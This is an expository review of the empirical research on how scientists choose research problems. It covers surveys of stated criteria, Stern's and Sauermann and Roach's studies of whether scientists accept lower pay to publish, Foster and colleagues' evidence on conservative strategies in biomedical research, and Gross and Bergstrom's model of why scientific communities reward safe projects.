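# How scientists choose research problems: the empirical evidence

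## What problem choice is and how it is studied

Problem choice is a researcher's decision about which question, topic or project to work on next. Scientists usually say that curiosity, judgment or taste guides their choice. Sociologists have studied what scientists work on since the 1930s, and economists and bibliometricians (who study science by counting its publications) began doing so later. These researchers have found that money, tools, rivals, employers and past work strongly affect the choice.

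A biologist who wants to know how liver cells respond to a drug might treat some cells, leave others alone, and measure the activity of every gene in both. This gives her a list of several hundred genes whose activity changed. Following up just one could take a doctoral student years, so she has to choose. A few of the genes are famous, and she can order antibodies and mutant mice to study them. Others are new to her. Biologists mostly choose the famous ones. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined 148 studies of this type, which together identified 18,295 genes and named 161 in their titles or abstracts.

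### Levels of choice

Long before she chose this gene, the biologist chose biology over physics (her field) and, within biology, how the liver handles drugs (her topic). Studying the gene is her project. She then makes smaller decisions about the next experiment, such as whether to delete the gene or attach a fluorescent tag to its protein. A person can change often at one level and rarely at another. If she picks a gene nobody has heard of, she has a new project, but her field and topic stay the same.

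Each level is studied with different data. Choices of field are recorded in degrees and applications. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) compared the subject of PhD applicants' earlier degrees with the subject they applied to study, and measured the distance in three ways: whether the applicant changed specialty, how often applicants from one field apply to the other, and how much the two fields differ in their language. The average move lowered the chance of admission by 1.09, 0.87 or 0.80 percentage points, depending on the measure. These estimates are roughly similar, though the largest is about a third bigger than the smallest.

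Topics have to be inferred, because scientists do not declare them. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* linked two of a scientist's papers if they cited the same earlier work, and treated each dense cluster of linked papers as a topic. Papers in the same cluster tended to share a code in the subject classification that physicists use, which is some evidence that the clusters are real topics. Projects can be identified more directly from papers and grants. The choice of the next experiment leaves almost no public record, so studying it requires laboratory notebooks, interviews or observation in the lab.

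Different people may also choose at different levels. *Accounting for Impact?* describes Dutch biomedical laboratories where the group head spots promising topics, mostly from an office, while junior colleagues and technicians carry out the experiments. A doctoral student there has some say over tomorrow's experiment and perhaps very little over the topic, yet in a database of papers the student would appear to have chosen both.

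### Four kinds of evidence

It helps to distinguish stated reasons from observed choices. A stated reason is what a researcher says guided a choice, in an interview, survey or essay. An observed choice is what the researcher did, as shown by papers, grants, job decisions or laboratory records.

Interviews and laboratory observation give the closest view of how scientists reason about which problems to pursue. In *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* (2020), an earth scientist explains that a project to map and date the earliest volcanic rocks associated with Yellowstone suited her group and mattered because eruptions of that type played a part in major extinctions. Many of the experts interviewed talked about how they had framed a problem before they discussed why it was worth solving, so scientists may not usually find an important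 question first and then work out how to attack it. Laboratory observation can also reveal pressures that publications don't mention. The head of one Dutch surgical oncology group required incoming students to agree to earn a minimum number of "impact points" from publications before they could submit a thesis.

Interview studies have small samples and rely on unreliable memories. Scientists also describe their choices after they know how those choices turned out. Few interview studies check these accounts against documents from the time. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg did so in *Postmature scientific discovery?* (1986), when they reconstructed Lederberg's decision in the 1940s to look for sexual reproduction in bacteria. They checked his recollections because they considered oral history and autobiography prone to "unconscious falsification".

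With surveys, researchers can ask hundreds or thousands of scientists the same questions and compare disciplines, ages or employers. The answers are still stated reasons, though, and respondents can rate only the reasons the questionnaire offers. They may also prefer reasons that sound respectable. Busch, Lacy and Sachs were appropriately cautious in calling agricultural scientists' criteria "perceived criteria" in the title of their 1983 paper.

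Large-scale analyses of papers and grants use observed choices, so they don't depend on scientists' memory or vanity. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) took 6,455,756 abstracts from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database, and linked two chemicals whenever they appeared in the same article. They could then check whether each later article repeated a known link, made a new one between known chemicals, or introduced a chemical that was not yet in the network. But two chemicals may appear in the same article for incidental reasons, and link counts don't show scientists' motives. It is also usually unknown what else a scientist could have worked on. The gene studies are an exception because biologists deposit their full lists of flagged genes, so the ones they passed over can be counted. Even then, the counts don't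 show why some genes are neglected. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* argues that it is partly because standard methods suit those genes badly.

Finding out what causes a choice requires comparing researchers who were exposed to some influence with similar researchers who were not. In a randomized experiment, a funder can create these groups by assigning money or information by lot. In a natural experiment, an outside event separates them. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* used the US National Institutes of Health's investigations this way, comparing scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China with scientists who had not. The first group's work lost impact, as measured by citations, but the study could not determine whether the work had got worse or others had become reluctant to cite it. The study also measured output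 and citations, not the topics scientists chose. Experiments give the best evidence on cause, but only for the influence tested and the outcome recorded.

### The publication filter

Most of the large-scale evidence comes from published papers, and failed or abandoned projects rarely produce papers. The resulting bias, the publication filter, can be severe. Suppose scientists in a field start 600 safe projects and 400 risky ones, and 90% of the safe projects and 15% of the risky ones end in a paper. Risky projects would then make up 40% of the projects started but only 10% of those published.

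| | Projects started | Papers published | Share of projects | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 600 | 540 | 60% | 90% |
| Risky | 400 | 60 | 40% | 10% |

These scientists take a risk in four of every ten projects, but only one in ten of their published papers is risky, so anyone who reads only the journals will underestimate how often they take risks. Scientists in a more timid field could publish the same number of each kind of paper. If they started 600 safe projects and 67 risky ones, and nine in ten of each succeeded, they would also publish 540 safe papers and about 60 risky ones.

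Suppose a fraction *a* of projects are risky, and risky and safe projects are published with probabilities *r* and *s*. The risky share of the literature is then *ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*s*). Researchers can measure this share from journals, but to recover *a*, which describes scientists' choices, they also need the ratio of *r* to *s*, which journals don't report.

The best-known numbers come from Foster and colleagues, who found that 85.8% of the links in the literature they studied repeated known ones and 14.2% were new in some way. They note that part of this gap must come from unconventional projects that failed and were never published. If attempts at new links were published half as often as attempts at old ones, about a quarter of all attempts would have been at new links, which is still a minority but well above the published share. Trends are safer to interpret than levels here,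 because a publication filter that stays the same from year to year cannot produce a change by itself.

Lederberg's famous search for gene exchange in the bacterium *E. coli* could easily have gone unpublished. With the techniques of 1946, only about five per cent of strains would have shown any exchange. With almost any other strain, he and his collaborator Edward Tatum would have had a negative result that proved nothing, and probably no paper. Zuckerman and Lederberg explain that the two men could take this risk because Lederberg was a medical student who did not need a publishable thesis and Tatum had plenty of other projects running. Scientists at stages in between, with a record to build, could less easily take such a risk.

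Some sources include projects that publication records miss. Grant applications describe projects before their outcomes are known, and notebooks and interviews can reveal abandoned ones. None of these sources covers nearly as much research as a publication database.

### Risk, novelty and pivot

"Bold research" can mean at least three different things, which writers on the subject often treat as one. Risk is the chance that a project fails or yields nothing publishable. Novelty is how far a piece of work departs from earlier work in the field, and a pivot is how far it departs from the author's own earlier work.

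In *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, the economists Franzoni and Stephan (2021) give an example of a scientist who took a risk by staying with his research topic. James Allison had spent most of his career on antibodies that block CTLA-4, a molecule that damps down the immune system's response to cancer. By the mid-2000s, cancer vaccines had produced disappointing results, several related antibodies had caused serious harm, and drug companies had lost interest in the approach. Allison kept working on it with a small biotech company. The drug won US approval in 2011, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2018.

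Archaeological research is often novel without being very risky. Once archaeologists have identified a site, a dig there will almost certainly turn up objects that nobody has described. It is uncertain how important the finds will be, but there will be something to publish. Scientists can also change fields without taking on much novelty or risk. For example, an ecologist who is good at statistics might join a Cochrane review, which rigorously pools existing studies of a medical treatment. The ecologist would be new to medicine, but the review would draw on studies that medical researchers had already done, and Franzoni and Stephan count such reviews among the projects with virtually no risk.

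Franzoni and Stephan define "risk" more broadly than the definition above, to cover the whole spread of outcomes, including good ones. In their sense, a dig carries some risk because its value is uncertain. Their warning that no observed behaviour can simply stand in for risk holds under either definition. Large datasets of published papers show novelty and pivots but not the chance of failure, so researchers tend to assume, often reasonably, that a rare type of paper is a risky one.

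### Two meanings of taste

The word "taste" also has two meanings in this literature. When scientists praise a colleague's research taste, they mean the judgment, often hard to put into words, of which problems are worth working on. Economists who write about a taste for science mean a preference for autonomy, publishing, peer recognition and basic research, for which a scientist may accept lower pay. The biologist shows a taste for science if she turns down a better-paid job because the company would not let her publish. Her research taste is her judgment of which gene is worth studying. Unlike a preference, research taste can be right or wrong, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

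### From Merton to large datasets

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton began the empirical study of problem choice with his 1938 monograph, *Science, Technology and Society in Seventeenth-Century England*. According to *The Three Merton Theses* (Enebakk, 2007), Merton drew on 6,034 entries in the *Dictionary of National Biography* and about 2,000 articles published in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society between 1665 and 1702. He used them to trace shifts of interest towards science as a whole, between the sciences, and between problems within a science. He asked whether problem choice was "a wholly personal concern" or whether social forces guided it.

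Merton answered that economic and military needs had played some part. His main example was longitude, which ships' captains could not determine at sea. He saw Isaac Newton's theory of the moon's motion as a high point of the work prompted by this need. But Shapin (1988) stresses in *Understanding the Merton Thesis* that Merton conceded English scientists might have spread their attention in much the same way without any outside pressure. Merton also thought that over short periods scientists mostly follow problems raised by their own latest results, in a passage that the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes at length. His caution was warranted, because he had no similar country without a navy to compare with England.

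Hardly anyone took up this half of the book. Readers argued instead about its other claim, that Puritan values had helped science to gain respect, and Merton later estimated that nine discussions in ten dealt with that part alone. Zuckerman (1989), in *The Other Merton Thesis*, tried to draw attention to the neglected chapters. She had published a paper on theory choice and problem choice in *Sociological Inquiry* in 1978, directly before one by Thomas Gieryn on why scientists keep or change their problems. In 1987 the physicist John Ziman, who argued that science was turning from an individual enterprise into a managed institution, wrote in *Minerva* on the "problem of 'problem choice'". The same year, Joan Fujimura published a study of how cancer researchers construct "do-able" problems. In this literature, a problem is doable if a researcher can assemble the skills, materials, money and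 time needed to solve it.

These earlier works were mostly case studies, theoretical papers and counts within a single discipline. Digital databases made much larger studies possible. Foster and colleagues analysed more than three thousand MEDLINE abstracts for every article in Merton's study, and researchers now use the same approach to study grants, citations and the careers of individual scientists. But Merton also read the letters and diaries of his seventeenth-century scientists, and very few of the newer studies combine their counts with similar sources.

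## What scientists say guides their choices

Young scientists mostly learn to choose problems by watching their supervisors, and few senior scientists write down how they do it. Those who do tend to think their colleagues choose badly. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. While working at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, he had asked the chemists he ate lunch with what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later, he asked which important problems they were working on. He argued that scientists who don't work on important problems are unlikely to do important work.

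Hamming called a problem important only if it had large consequences and scientists had a reasonable way to attack it. He therefore didn't count time travel or antigravity, though either would be extremely valuable. He said that great scientists keep ten or twenty large problems in mind and drop everything else when they see a way to attack one.

The systems biologist Uri Alon also weighs a problem's value against the chance of solving it. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), he plots problems by feasibility, for instance how long the project is likely to take, and by interest, which is how much it would add to knowledge. Suppose project A would take one year and teach us a little, B would take three years and teach us a lot, and C would take four years and teach us a moderate amount. B is faster than C and teaches us more, so a scientist can rule out C. A is faster than B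 but teaches us less, so both remain. Optimization theorists call the remaining options the Pareto front. The diagram doesn't show which of them to pick, and Alon thinks the choice depends on career stage. A new doctoral student should take something like A, since early success builds confidence. A new head of a laboratory will spend at least ten years in the field, and may want a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects.

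Alon and Hamming seem to disagree about who should decide what is worth working on. Hamming expected the chemists to be able to name their field's important problems. Alon would be wary of such a list, because he thinks loud opinions at conferences and in departments drown out a scientist's own interests. He suggests asking which problem you would work on if you were the only person on earth. He claims scientists who follow their own interests do better science, but his only evidence is his experience and that of his students and colleagues. The claim is plausible, since people work harder on what fascinates them. But scientists also learn what to find fascinating from their teachers and colleagues, so their own interests may be hard to separate from other people's opinions.

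The bioengineer Michael Fischbach teaches a Stanford course on choosing problems, which he developed with his late mentor Christopher Walsh. In *How to pick* (Stanford News, 2024), he observes that people treat "good taste in problems" as a rare trait, and wonders how to teach it to someone who doesn't know where to start. His main advice is to spend more time choosing, and he encourages students to brainstorm for months. Alon similarly forbids new members of his laboratory to commit to a project in their first three months. Fischbach also warns against picking a problem because it is easy or joining a trend too late. He thinks scientists should be open about risk, since nothing worth doing is sure to succeed. He also advises planning several routes so that they can switch when one fails.

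These are successful scientists describing how others ought to choose. Someone who spent twenty years on an important problem and got nowhere is unlikely to be invited to give such a talk, so the advice is subject to something like the publication filter. Alon also writes that, because nobody discusses how to choose problems, scientists may in practice choose whatever will get them into valued journals and then into a permanent job. He thinks many current projects are easy but not very interesting, and many others are both difficult and dull, partly because scientists assume that hard problems must be good ones.

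### Which criteria scientists rate highly

Surveys show whether less famous scientists give similar reasons. In the best-known early survey, the sociologists Busch, Lacy and Sachs sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 1,876 American agricultural scientists. It took about two hours to complete, and 1,431 of them returned it. Respondents rated 21 criteria for choosing a research problem from 1 (not important) to 7 (very important).

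Enjoyment of "this kind of research" came first, with an average of 5.86, followed by importance to society at 5.59. The availability of facilities came third and scientific curiosity fourth. The chance of publishing in a professional journal came sixth, at 4.89, and funding ninth, at 4.75, though the difference between these two was not statistically significant. Whether a topic was "hot" came fifteenth, and colleagues' approval eighteenth.

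But some of these answers are hard to interpret. Scientists who rated importance to society highly also tended to give high ratings to clear empirical results and the marketability of the final product, but they tended not to see improving communities or living standards as equally important goals of research. So "importance to society" seems to have meant different things to different people. Enjoyment is also ambiguous. In interviews for the same project, one scientist said that wanting to work outdoors had greatly influenced his choices, and a plant pathologist traced his research interests to his hobby of ornamental gardening. These are good reasons to choose a field or a way of working, but they don't explain why someone picks one outdoor project over another.

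The ratings are somewhat related to the scientists' circumstances. Agricultural economists, who spent three-quarters of their research time in the office, rated facilities at 3.5, whereas animal scientists rated them at 5.8. Horticulturists rated clients' needs at 5.8, while basic scientists rated them at 3.2. Scientists who spent more of their time advising farmers gave more weight to what farmers told them. If everyone had given the most respectable answers, the differences between fields would probably have been smaller. However, average ratings for enjoyment did not differ significantly between fields.

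Later surveys produced much the same ranking. *The enduring pursuit of public science at U.S. land-grant universities*, by Barham, Foltz and Melo, draws on four surveys of agricultural and life scientists between 1989 and 2015, with 3,047 responses in all. The 52 universities have a public mission to support agriculture, and during this period they came under pressure to patent and commercialize their research. On a five-point scale, enjoyment averaged 4.46, curiosity 4.14 and importance to society 4.05, compared with 2.82 for requests from clients and 2.33 for marketability. These preferences barely changed in 26 years, and they held for men and women and for scientists with and without tenure.

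These surveys are good evidence that commercialization did not change what these scientists said they valued. They are weaker evidence about career pressure, because a scientist can be indifferent to the market and still care about promotion. The same scientists said their universities rewarded the number of research articles most, followed by the quality of the articles and then grant money. They thought that publications and grants counted for more in 2005 and 2015 than they had before. So the perceived rewards changed while the stated reasons for choosing problems stayed the same. The surveys can't show whether scientists resisted the new pressure or adapted to it and kept describing their choices in the old way.

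Scientists' stated reasons differ much more between types of employer. In *Choice of Research Priorities by Public and Private Sector Scientists*, Welsh, Glenna and colleagues asked similar questions of ten scientists and research administrators at the US Agricultural Research Service, a government agency, ten university scientists, and ten scientists and research managers at biotechnology firms. The averages below are on a seven-point scale.

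| Criterion | Government | University | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying scientific curiosity | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Chance of journal publication | 6.1 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Availability of public funding | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Marketability of the final product | 5.7 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| Potential to patent and license | 3.4 | 2.8 | 6.1 |

Each group had ten people, so only the large differences deserve much weight, but several are very large. Curious people may prefer universities, people may learn to care about whatever their employer rewards, or both may be true.

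Hugo Horta and João Santos (2016) built a broader questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Research Agendas Inventory. Researchers rate how much they agree with statements about their own work and receive scores on dimensions such as ambition, willingness to enter other fields, tolerance of scarce funding and the influence of a mentor. These scores are more useful than a single ranking for describing how researchers differ.

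In all of these questionnaires, a scientist can rate a criterion as very important even if it didn't decide what she worked on. Suppose a plant scientist would enjoy five projects equally but has a grant for only one. She could truthfully give enjoyment a 7 and funding a 4, even though the grant determined her choice. Enjoyment ruled out projects that she never seriously considered. Busch, Lacy and Sachs also drew their sample from scientists who already had a project in a national register of agricultural research, so they missed people who had given up on a project because they couldn't pay for it, and who might have rated funding higher.

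### What scientists will give up

Scientists give up nothing by rating freedom or curiosity highly on a questionnaire, so economists have tested the taste for science by checking whether scientists will accept lower pay for jobs that let them publish or choose their own projects.

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) began with two reasons a company might let its researchers publish. Scientists may like publishing enough to accept lower pay. Taking part in open science may also make the company more productive, perhaps because its researchers hear about discoveries sooner, and the company may share the gains through higher pay. These effects push salaries in opposite directions, so whether jobs that allow publication will pay more or less can't be predicted from theory alone.

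Comparing salaries at the two kinds of company would not answer the question either, because it can hide a pay cut. The best scientists gain most from publishing, and companies that allow it tend to hire better scientists, who can command higher salaries anywhere. In the invented example below, one biologist is in great demand and the other is not, but both would have to accept 25% less to be allowed to publish.

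| | Offers that allow publication | Offers that forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Biologist in great demand | three at $60,000 | one at $80,000 |
| Biologist in less demand | one at $36,000 | three at $48,000 |
| Average of all offers | $54,000 | $56,000 |

Most of the offers that allow publication went to the biologist whom everyone wanted, which raises the average for those offers. The averages with and without publication differ by less than 4%, so comparing them alone could wrongly suggest that publishing costs scientists almost nothing.

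Stern avoided the problem by comparing offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs, most of them postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD), and kept the 66 who had received at least two research offers. Together they had 166 offers. His basic equation can be written as

log(salary) = *a* + *bP* + error,

where *P* is 1 if the job allows publication and 0 if it does not. Each biologist has her own value of *a*, which absorbs her ability and anything else about her that is the same for all her offers. The coefficient *b* then measures how salary changes with permission to publish. When Stern gave everyone the same *a*, *b* was 0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he let *a* vary between people, *b* became −0.27. This corresponds to a salary about 24% lower, close to the 25% that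 Stern quotes.

The result held when he accounted for stock options, bonuses, promotion prospects and the type of employer. That makes it less likely that the biologists were accepting lower salaries now in exchange for more money later, or that the gap only reflected low university pay. When he excluded academic jobs, the estimated pay cut became somewhat smaller and only marginally significant.

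The 25% estimate is still quite uncertain. Stern had usable salary data for 123 offers, and more than nine in ten of the jobs allowed publication, so at most about a dozen of those offers can have forbidden it. Companies that forbid publication might also differ from the others in ways he didn't measure. If they demanded longer hours, for example, part of the higher salary would be payment for the hours. Everyone in the main analysis had several offers, so the results may not apply to scientists with fewer options.

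Freedom to choose projects is more relevant to problem choice than permission to publish, but Stern's evidence that scientists accept lower pay for that freedom is weaker. He asked the biologists to rank their offers by overall pay and by flexibility in choosing projects. Only 16 of 53 (30%) gave the best-paid job the top rank for flexibility. They had about two and a half offers each, so the figure would be roughly 40% if pay and flexibility were unrelated. When Stern statistically compared each biologist's own offers, more flexible jobs also ranked lower on pay, though this was only marginally significant without the academic jobs. Jobs that let biologists continue their postdoctoral research offered lower salaries too, but that difference was no longer significant at the 10% level once Stern accounted for the type of employer.

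Stern's estimate is an average, and scientists differ greatly in how much they care about publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to enter the job market. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to seek research jobs in industry would give it up without extra pay.

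The scientists whom companies most want may be the ones who mind giving up publishing, which would explain why secretive companies have to pay extra even though so many people don't mind. Sauermann and Roach found that candidates who considered themselves highly able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. These candidates also wanted higher pay than others when the job let them publish. A company that wants the best researchers may therefore have to let them publish or pay them more, while a less selective company can keep its results secret without paying much more. The two studies also measured different things. Stern recorded real offers to biologists, many of them postdocs at leading institutions, while Sauermann and Roach asked PhD candidates in many fields what they expected to want.

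Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, measured such preferences person by person. They asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept for industrial research jobs that differed only in their publishing opportunities. Someone who would accept $80,000 for a job with publishing and $90,000 for one without it values publishing at $10,000 a year. The method gives a dollar value for every respondent, including those who would never receive both kinds of offer. Its weakness is that the choices are hypothetical, so the salaries people name may differ from those they would actually accept.

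The life scientists also had different reasons for wanting to publish, such as getting a better job, winning funding or advancing science, and some seemed to regard publishing as a burden. These reasons predicted how much money they wanted in exchange for giving up publishing, even among those who rated it as equally important. Accepting lower pay in order to publish therefore doesn't necessarily show a taste for science. A scientist may do it because her papers will get her a better job later, and may care no more about open science than a colleague who takes the money.

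People also sort themselves between employers according to these preferences. In an earlier survey of science and engineering PhD students, published in 2010, Roach and Sauermann found that those who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia, cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in applied work. So at least some of the difference between university and industry scientists probably exists before either group starts work.

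The pay studies show that many scientists value publishing and autonomy enough to give up money for them, which is stronger evidence than a high rating on a questionnaire. But the studies don't show what scientists do with their freedom. Someone who accepts a lower salary to publish and win her colleagues' recognition has a strong reason to choose problems that journals and colleagues already value. And scientists who want autonomy don't necessarily want to do something new, since one of the freedoms Stern studied was permission to continue the same project as before.

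## Why safe, incremental projects dominate

Even scientists who are free to choose their projects mostly study things their field already knows about. Foster and colleagues measured this in biomedical chemistry by checking how each new article changed their network of chemicals. By 2008 the network contained 181,078 chemicals and almost 85 million links.

They distinguished five strategies. One, called a jump, is to introduce a new chemical. The other four link known chemicals, which form clusters that roughly match scientific subfields. A link within a cluster is a consolidation and a link between clusters is a bridge, and either can be new or a repeat. In 2007, for example, an article showed that a small protein fragment called NAP protects neurons against kainic acid, which can poison them. Both chemicals belonged to a cluster related to neurobiology, but no earlier article had linked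 them, so this was a new consolidation.

| Strategy | Share of links, 1983–2008 |
|---|---|
| Repeat consolidation or repeat bridge | 85.8% |
| New consolidation or new bridge | 12.4% |
| Jump to a new chemical | 1.8% |

These are shares of links, and they may make individual papers look more conservative than they are. An article that mentions ten chemicals contributes 45 links. If the study was designed to test one new link and the other 44 were already known, almost 98% of the article's links are repeats. UChicago Medicine's press release *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) stated that scientists were six times more likely to do "repeat" research than studies that created new links. That ratio compares links, so it doesn't show how many studies were of each kind.

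The mix of strategies hardly changed between 1983 and 2008, although opportunities for new work grew from 22 unexplored links for every known one to 188. If scientists kept dividing their effort in the same way, any particular unexplored link became about eight and a half times less likely to attract a study, relative to a known link. Foster and colleagues therefore concluded that scientists had become more focused on established knowledge.

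I would put less weight on this conclusion than on the stable mix itself.

Ten times as many chemicals make about a hundred times as many possible pairs, most of which are probably not worth testing. Foster and colleagues argue that scientists would still be missing opportunities even if they could safely dismiss the overwhelming majority of pairs, but they did not measure how many good opportunities remained. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* also found that biomedical scientists connect only a small share of the facts available to them, and lists negative results among the possible reasons.

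A study of yeast avoids much of this problem because it counts only links that turned out to be real. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (2009) took the known interactions between yeast genes and shuffled their years of discovery, keeping the number of discoveries in each year the same. In the shuffled histories, the protein interactions found by 1995 involved about 655 genes, compared with 390 in reality. For genetic interactions, the figures were 676 and 454. So biologists kept returning to familiar genes when there were real interactions to find among other genes, although finding some of them may have required methods that did not exist yet.

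### Whether a risky project pays

Novel papers receive more citations on average. Foster and colleagues sorted articles into three types and counted each article's citations in the three years after publication. Articles with only known links averaged 8.38 citations, articles with at least one new link averaged 11.00, and articles with at least one new chemical averaged 12.90. Citations to papers that used rarer strategies also varied more, so a novel paper's citations were harder to predict even after a journal had accepted it.

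A scientist also has to consider the chance of having no paper at all. If she cares only about her average number of citations, a new-link project is worth choosing when

*p*(new) × 11.00 ≥ *p*(repeat) × 8.38,

where *p* is the chance that the project ends in a publication. Dividing 8.38 by 11.00 gives 0.76, so the new-link project must be at least 76% as likely to succeed as the safe one. For a project with a new chemical, the threshold is 65%. If nine in ten safe projects succeed, the risky ones would have to succeed about 69% and 58% of the time.

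Foster and colleagues think real projects fall short of these thresholds, which would make safe work the better choice for anyone who wants citations. This is plausible, but it is a guess because they had no data on failed projects. New-link projects would average about a third fewer citations than safe ones if they succeeded half as often, and 18% more if they succeeded 90% as often.

The sum also treats all projects as equally long. Suppose each completed project takes a year, safe projects always succeed, and a scientist can tell after three months that a new-link project has failed. She can then drop it and start another. Her citations per year would be

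11*p* / (*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*)),

which matches the safe project's 8.38 when *p* is about 44%. Fischbach's advice to plan for failure could therefore make risky work much more attractive. But if new-link projects took two years whether or not they succeeded, even certain success would not be enough.

The citation averages are also an imperfect measure of the rewards for novelty. Three years may be too short for a field to appreciate an unusual paper, in which case the rewards are larger than they appear. But an article counts as new if it contains even one new link, so articles that mention many chemicals are more likely to qualify. If those articles also tend to report more work, some of their extra citations may be due to that work rather than to novelty.

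All these figures come from the 2013 preprint. The version published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015 covered the same period and the same number of prizes, according to PsyPost's *Pressure to publish or perish may discourage innovative research, UCLA study suggests* (2015). It also reached the same conclusion, that the extra reward for an innovative publication does not make up for the risk of failing to publish, as quoted in IFLScience's *Cautious topic choice hurting science*.

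### Prizes and other rewards

If risky projects are a bad bet, scientists who cared only about citations would do almost none. Scientists do some, so something else must attract them. Foster and colleagues suggest it is the small chance of extraordinary recognition.

To test this, Foster and colleagues listed 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry and collected the articles that winners had published in the 30 years before their awards. These articles, like very highly cited ones, contained a larger share of jumps and new consolidations than the literature as a whole. New consolidations are new links within a subfield, whereas people often associate great discoveries with connections between distant fields. Foster and colleagues suggest that new consolidations get noticed because an established community already cares about the chemicals involved.

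This shows that prizes and novelty are correlated, but it is weak evidence that scientists take risks to win prizes. Prize committees reward original discoveries, so winners would have unusually novel records even if all scientists took the same risks and the winners were lucky. Scientists who took similar risks and failed are missing from the comparison. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether high achievers start more risky projects, have better foresight or have better luck.

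Some scientists may also take risks because they enjoy exploring. Scientists rate enjoyment highly in surveys, so some might knowingly choose a project with fewer expected citations, even without hoping for a prize.

### What caution costs a field

A choice that helps a scientist's career may still be bad for science. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to estimate how a typical biomedical scientist picks a pair of molecules to study. They treated a molecule as important if it had many links in a network of molecules, and a problem as difficult if its two molecules were far apart in that network. Scientists mostly worked close to important molecules, and this preference became stronger over time.

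The team then simulated thousands of other strategies on a supercomputer, using a sample of the network. Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* that they measured a strategy's efficiency by how many experiments it needed to uncover a given proportion of the links. The scientists' actual strategy worked well in a young field but was inefficient in a mature one. The most efficient strategies became riskier as the field matured, which is the opposite of what scientists do.

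For example, suppose there are 100 possible pairs close to a famous molecule, half of which are real links, and 1,000 remote pairs, a tenth of which are real. At first, a scientist has a 50% chance of finding a link by testing a nearby pair and a 10% chance by testing a remote one. Once 90 of the nearby pairs have been tested, a scientist who picks at random from all 100 has only a 5% chance of finding a new link, so she would do better to test a remote pair.

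A scientist could avoid repeating other people's work if she knew what they had tested, but journals seldom report failed experiments. Rzhetsky and colleagues found that publishing these failures and taking more risks would each substantially speed up discovery.

Their measure of efficiency doesn't count repeat studies of a known link. But doctors need far more than one paper on a drug before they can prescribe it safely, and a second experiment may show that the first was wrong. In Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015), the statistician John Ioannidis said that synthesis and step-by-step progress may sometimes matter more than disruptive innovation. He still agreed that the incentives in biomedical research are poor, and called it "almost a joke" to expect truly innovative proposals to survive a panel of established scientists.

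Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, objected in the same article that the data don't show why scientists are cautious. They may be responding to career incentives, or they may have good scientific reasons to think the remote pairs are unpromising. The simulation can't settle this, because it scores strategies on how quickly they find links that scientists eventually found. It can't show how many worthwhile links scientists have missed.

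### Why honest failure looks like idleness

Scientists sit on hiring committees, review grants and judge each other's work, so they could presumably reward risk-taking if science would benefit from more of it. Gross and Bergstrom's *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024) offers an explanation for why they don't. A scientist with no results may have tried something difficult and been unlucky, or she may have done very little work. Her close colleagues might know which, but the wider scientific community sees only her publications and can't tell the difference.

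In one mathematical model, each scientist chooses how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt. Working harder directly makes her worse off, but choosing a riskier project does not. A riskier project is more likely to yield nothing publishable, but its results are more valuable on average if it succeeds. The community can base rewards only on results, and the total it has to distribute depends on how much science its members produce. It chooses the rewards that make its own members best off. Scientists prefer a steady income to an uncertain one with the same average.

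Suppose there are two kinds of project. The example below is invented, but as in Gross and Bergstrom's own example, the benefit of a reward is its square root, so a reward four times as large is only twice as good. The total reward the community gives out equals the total value its members produce. The burden of effort is the same throughout, so the table omits it.

| | Safe project | Risky project |
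|---|---|---|
| Chance of a publishable result | 90% | 50% |
| Value of a published result | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Average value per scientist | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Average benefit if everyone who works gets the same reward | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Average benefit if only those who publish get a reward | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Risky projects produce a third more value. If the community could see who was working, it would give everyone who worked the same reward, and scientists would be better off with risky projects. But it can't see this, so equal rewards would also go to people who did nothing. If it rewards only publications, half of those with risky projects get nothing, and scientists are better off if everyone chooses safe projects. Gross and Bergstrom's model also allows the community to reward those who fail, but idle scientists would collect that reward too, so it has to be small.

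A planner who cared mainly about scientific progress could get scientists to take risks by giving very large rewards for major discoveries and much smaller ones for minor discoveries. But many scientists would then receive little for years of work. They are better off under a more equal system that produces less science, and they choose that system because they largely govern themselves.

In Gross and Bergstrom's main numerical example, the community produces about 0.203 units of scientific value per person out of a possible 0.25, a loss of about 19%. Part of that loss comes from scientists working less hard, not from their caution. The percentage depends on the numbers Gross and Bergstrom chose for the example, so it is not an estimate of what real science loses.

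They proved that scientists take too little risk in the special case where effort affects only the chance of getting a publishable result. Effort probably also makes published results better. They have an example in which scientists are still too cautious when effort does both, but no general proof. They expect the result to hold widely but can't rule out exceptions.

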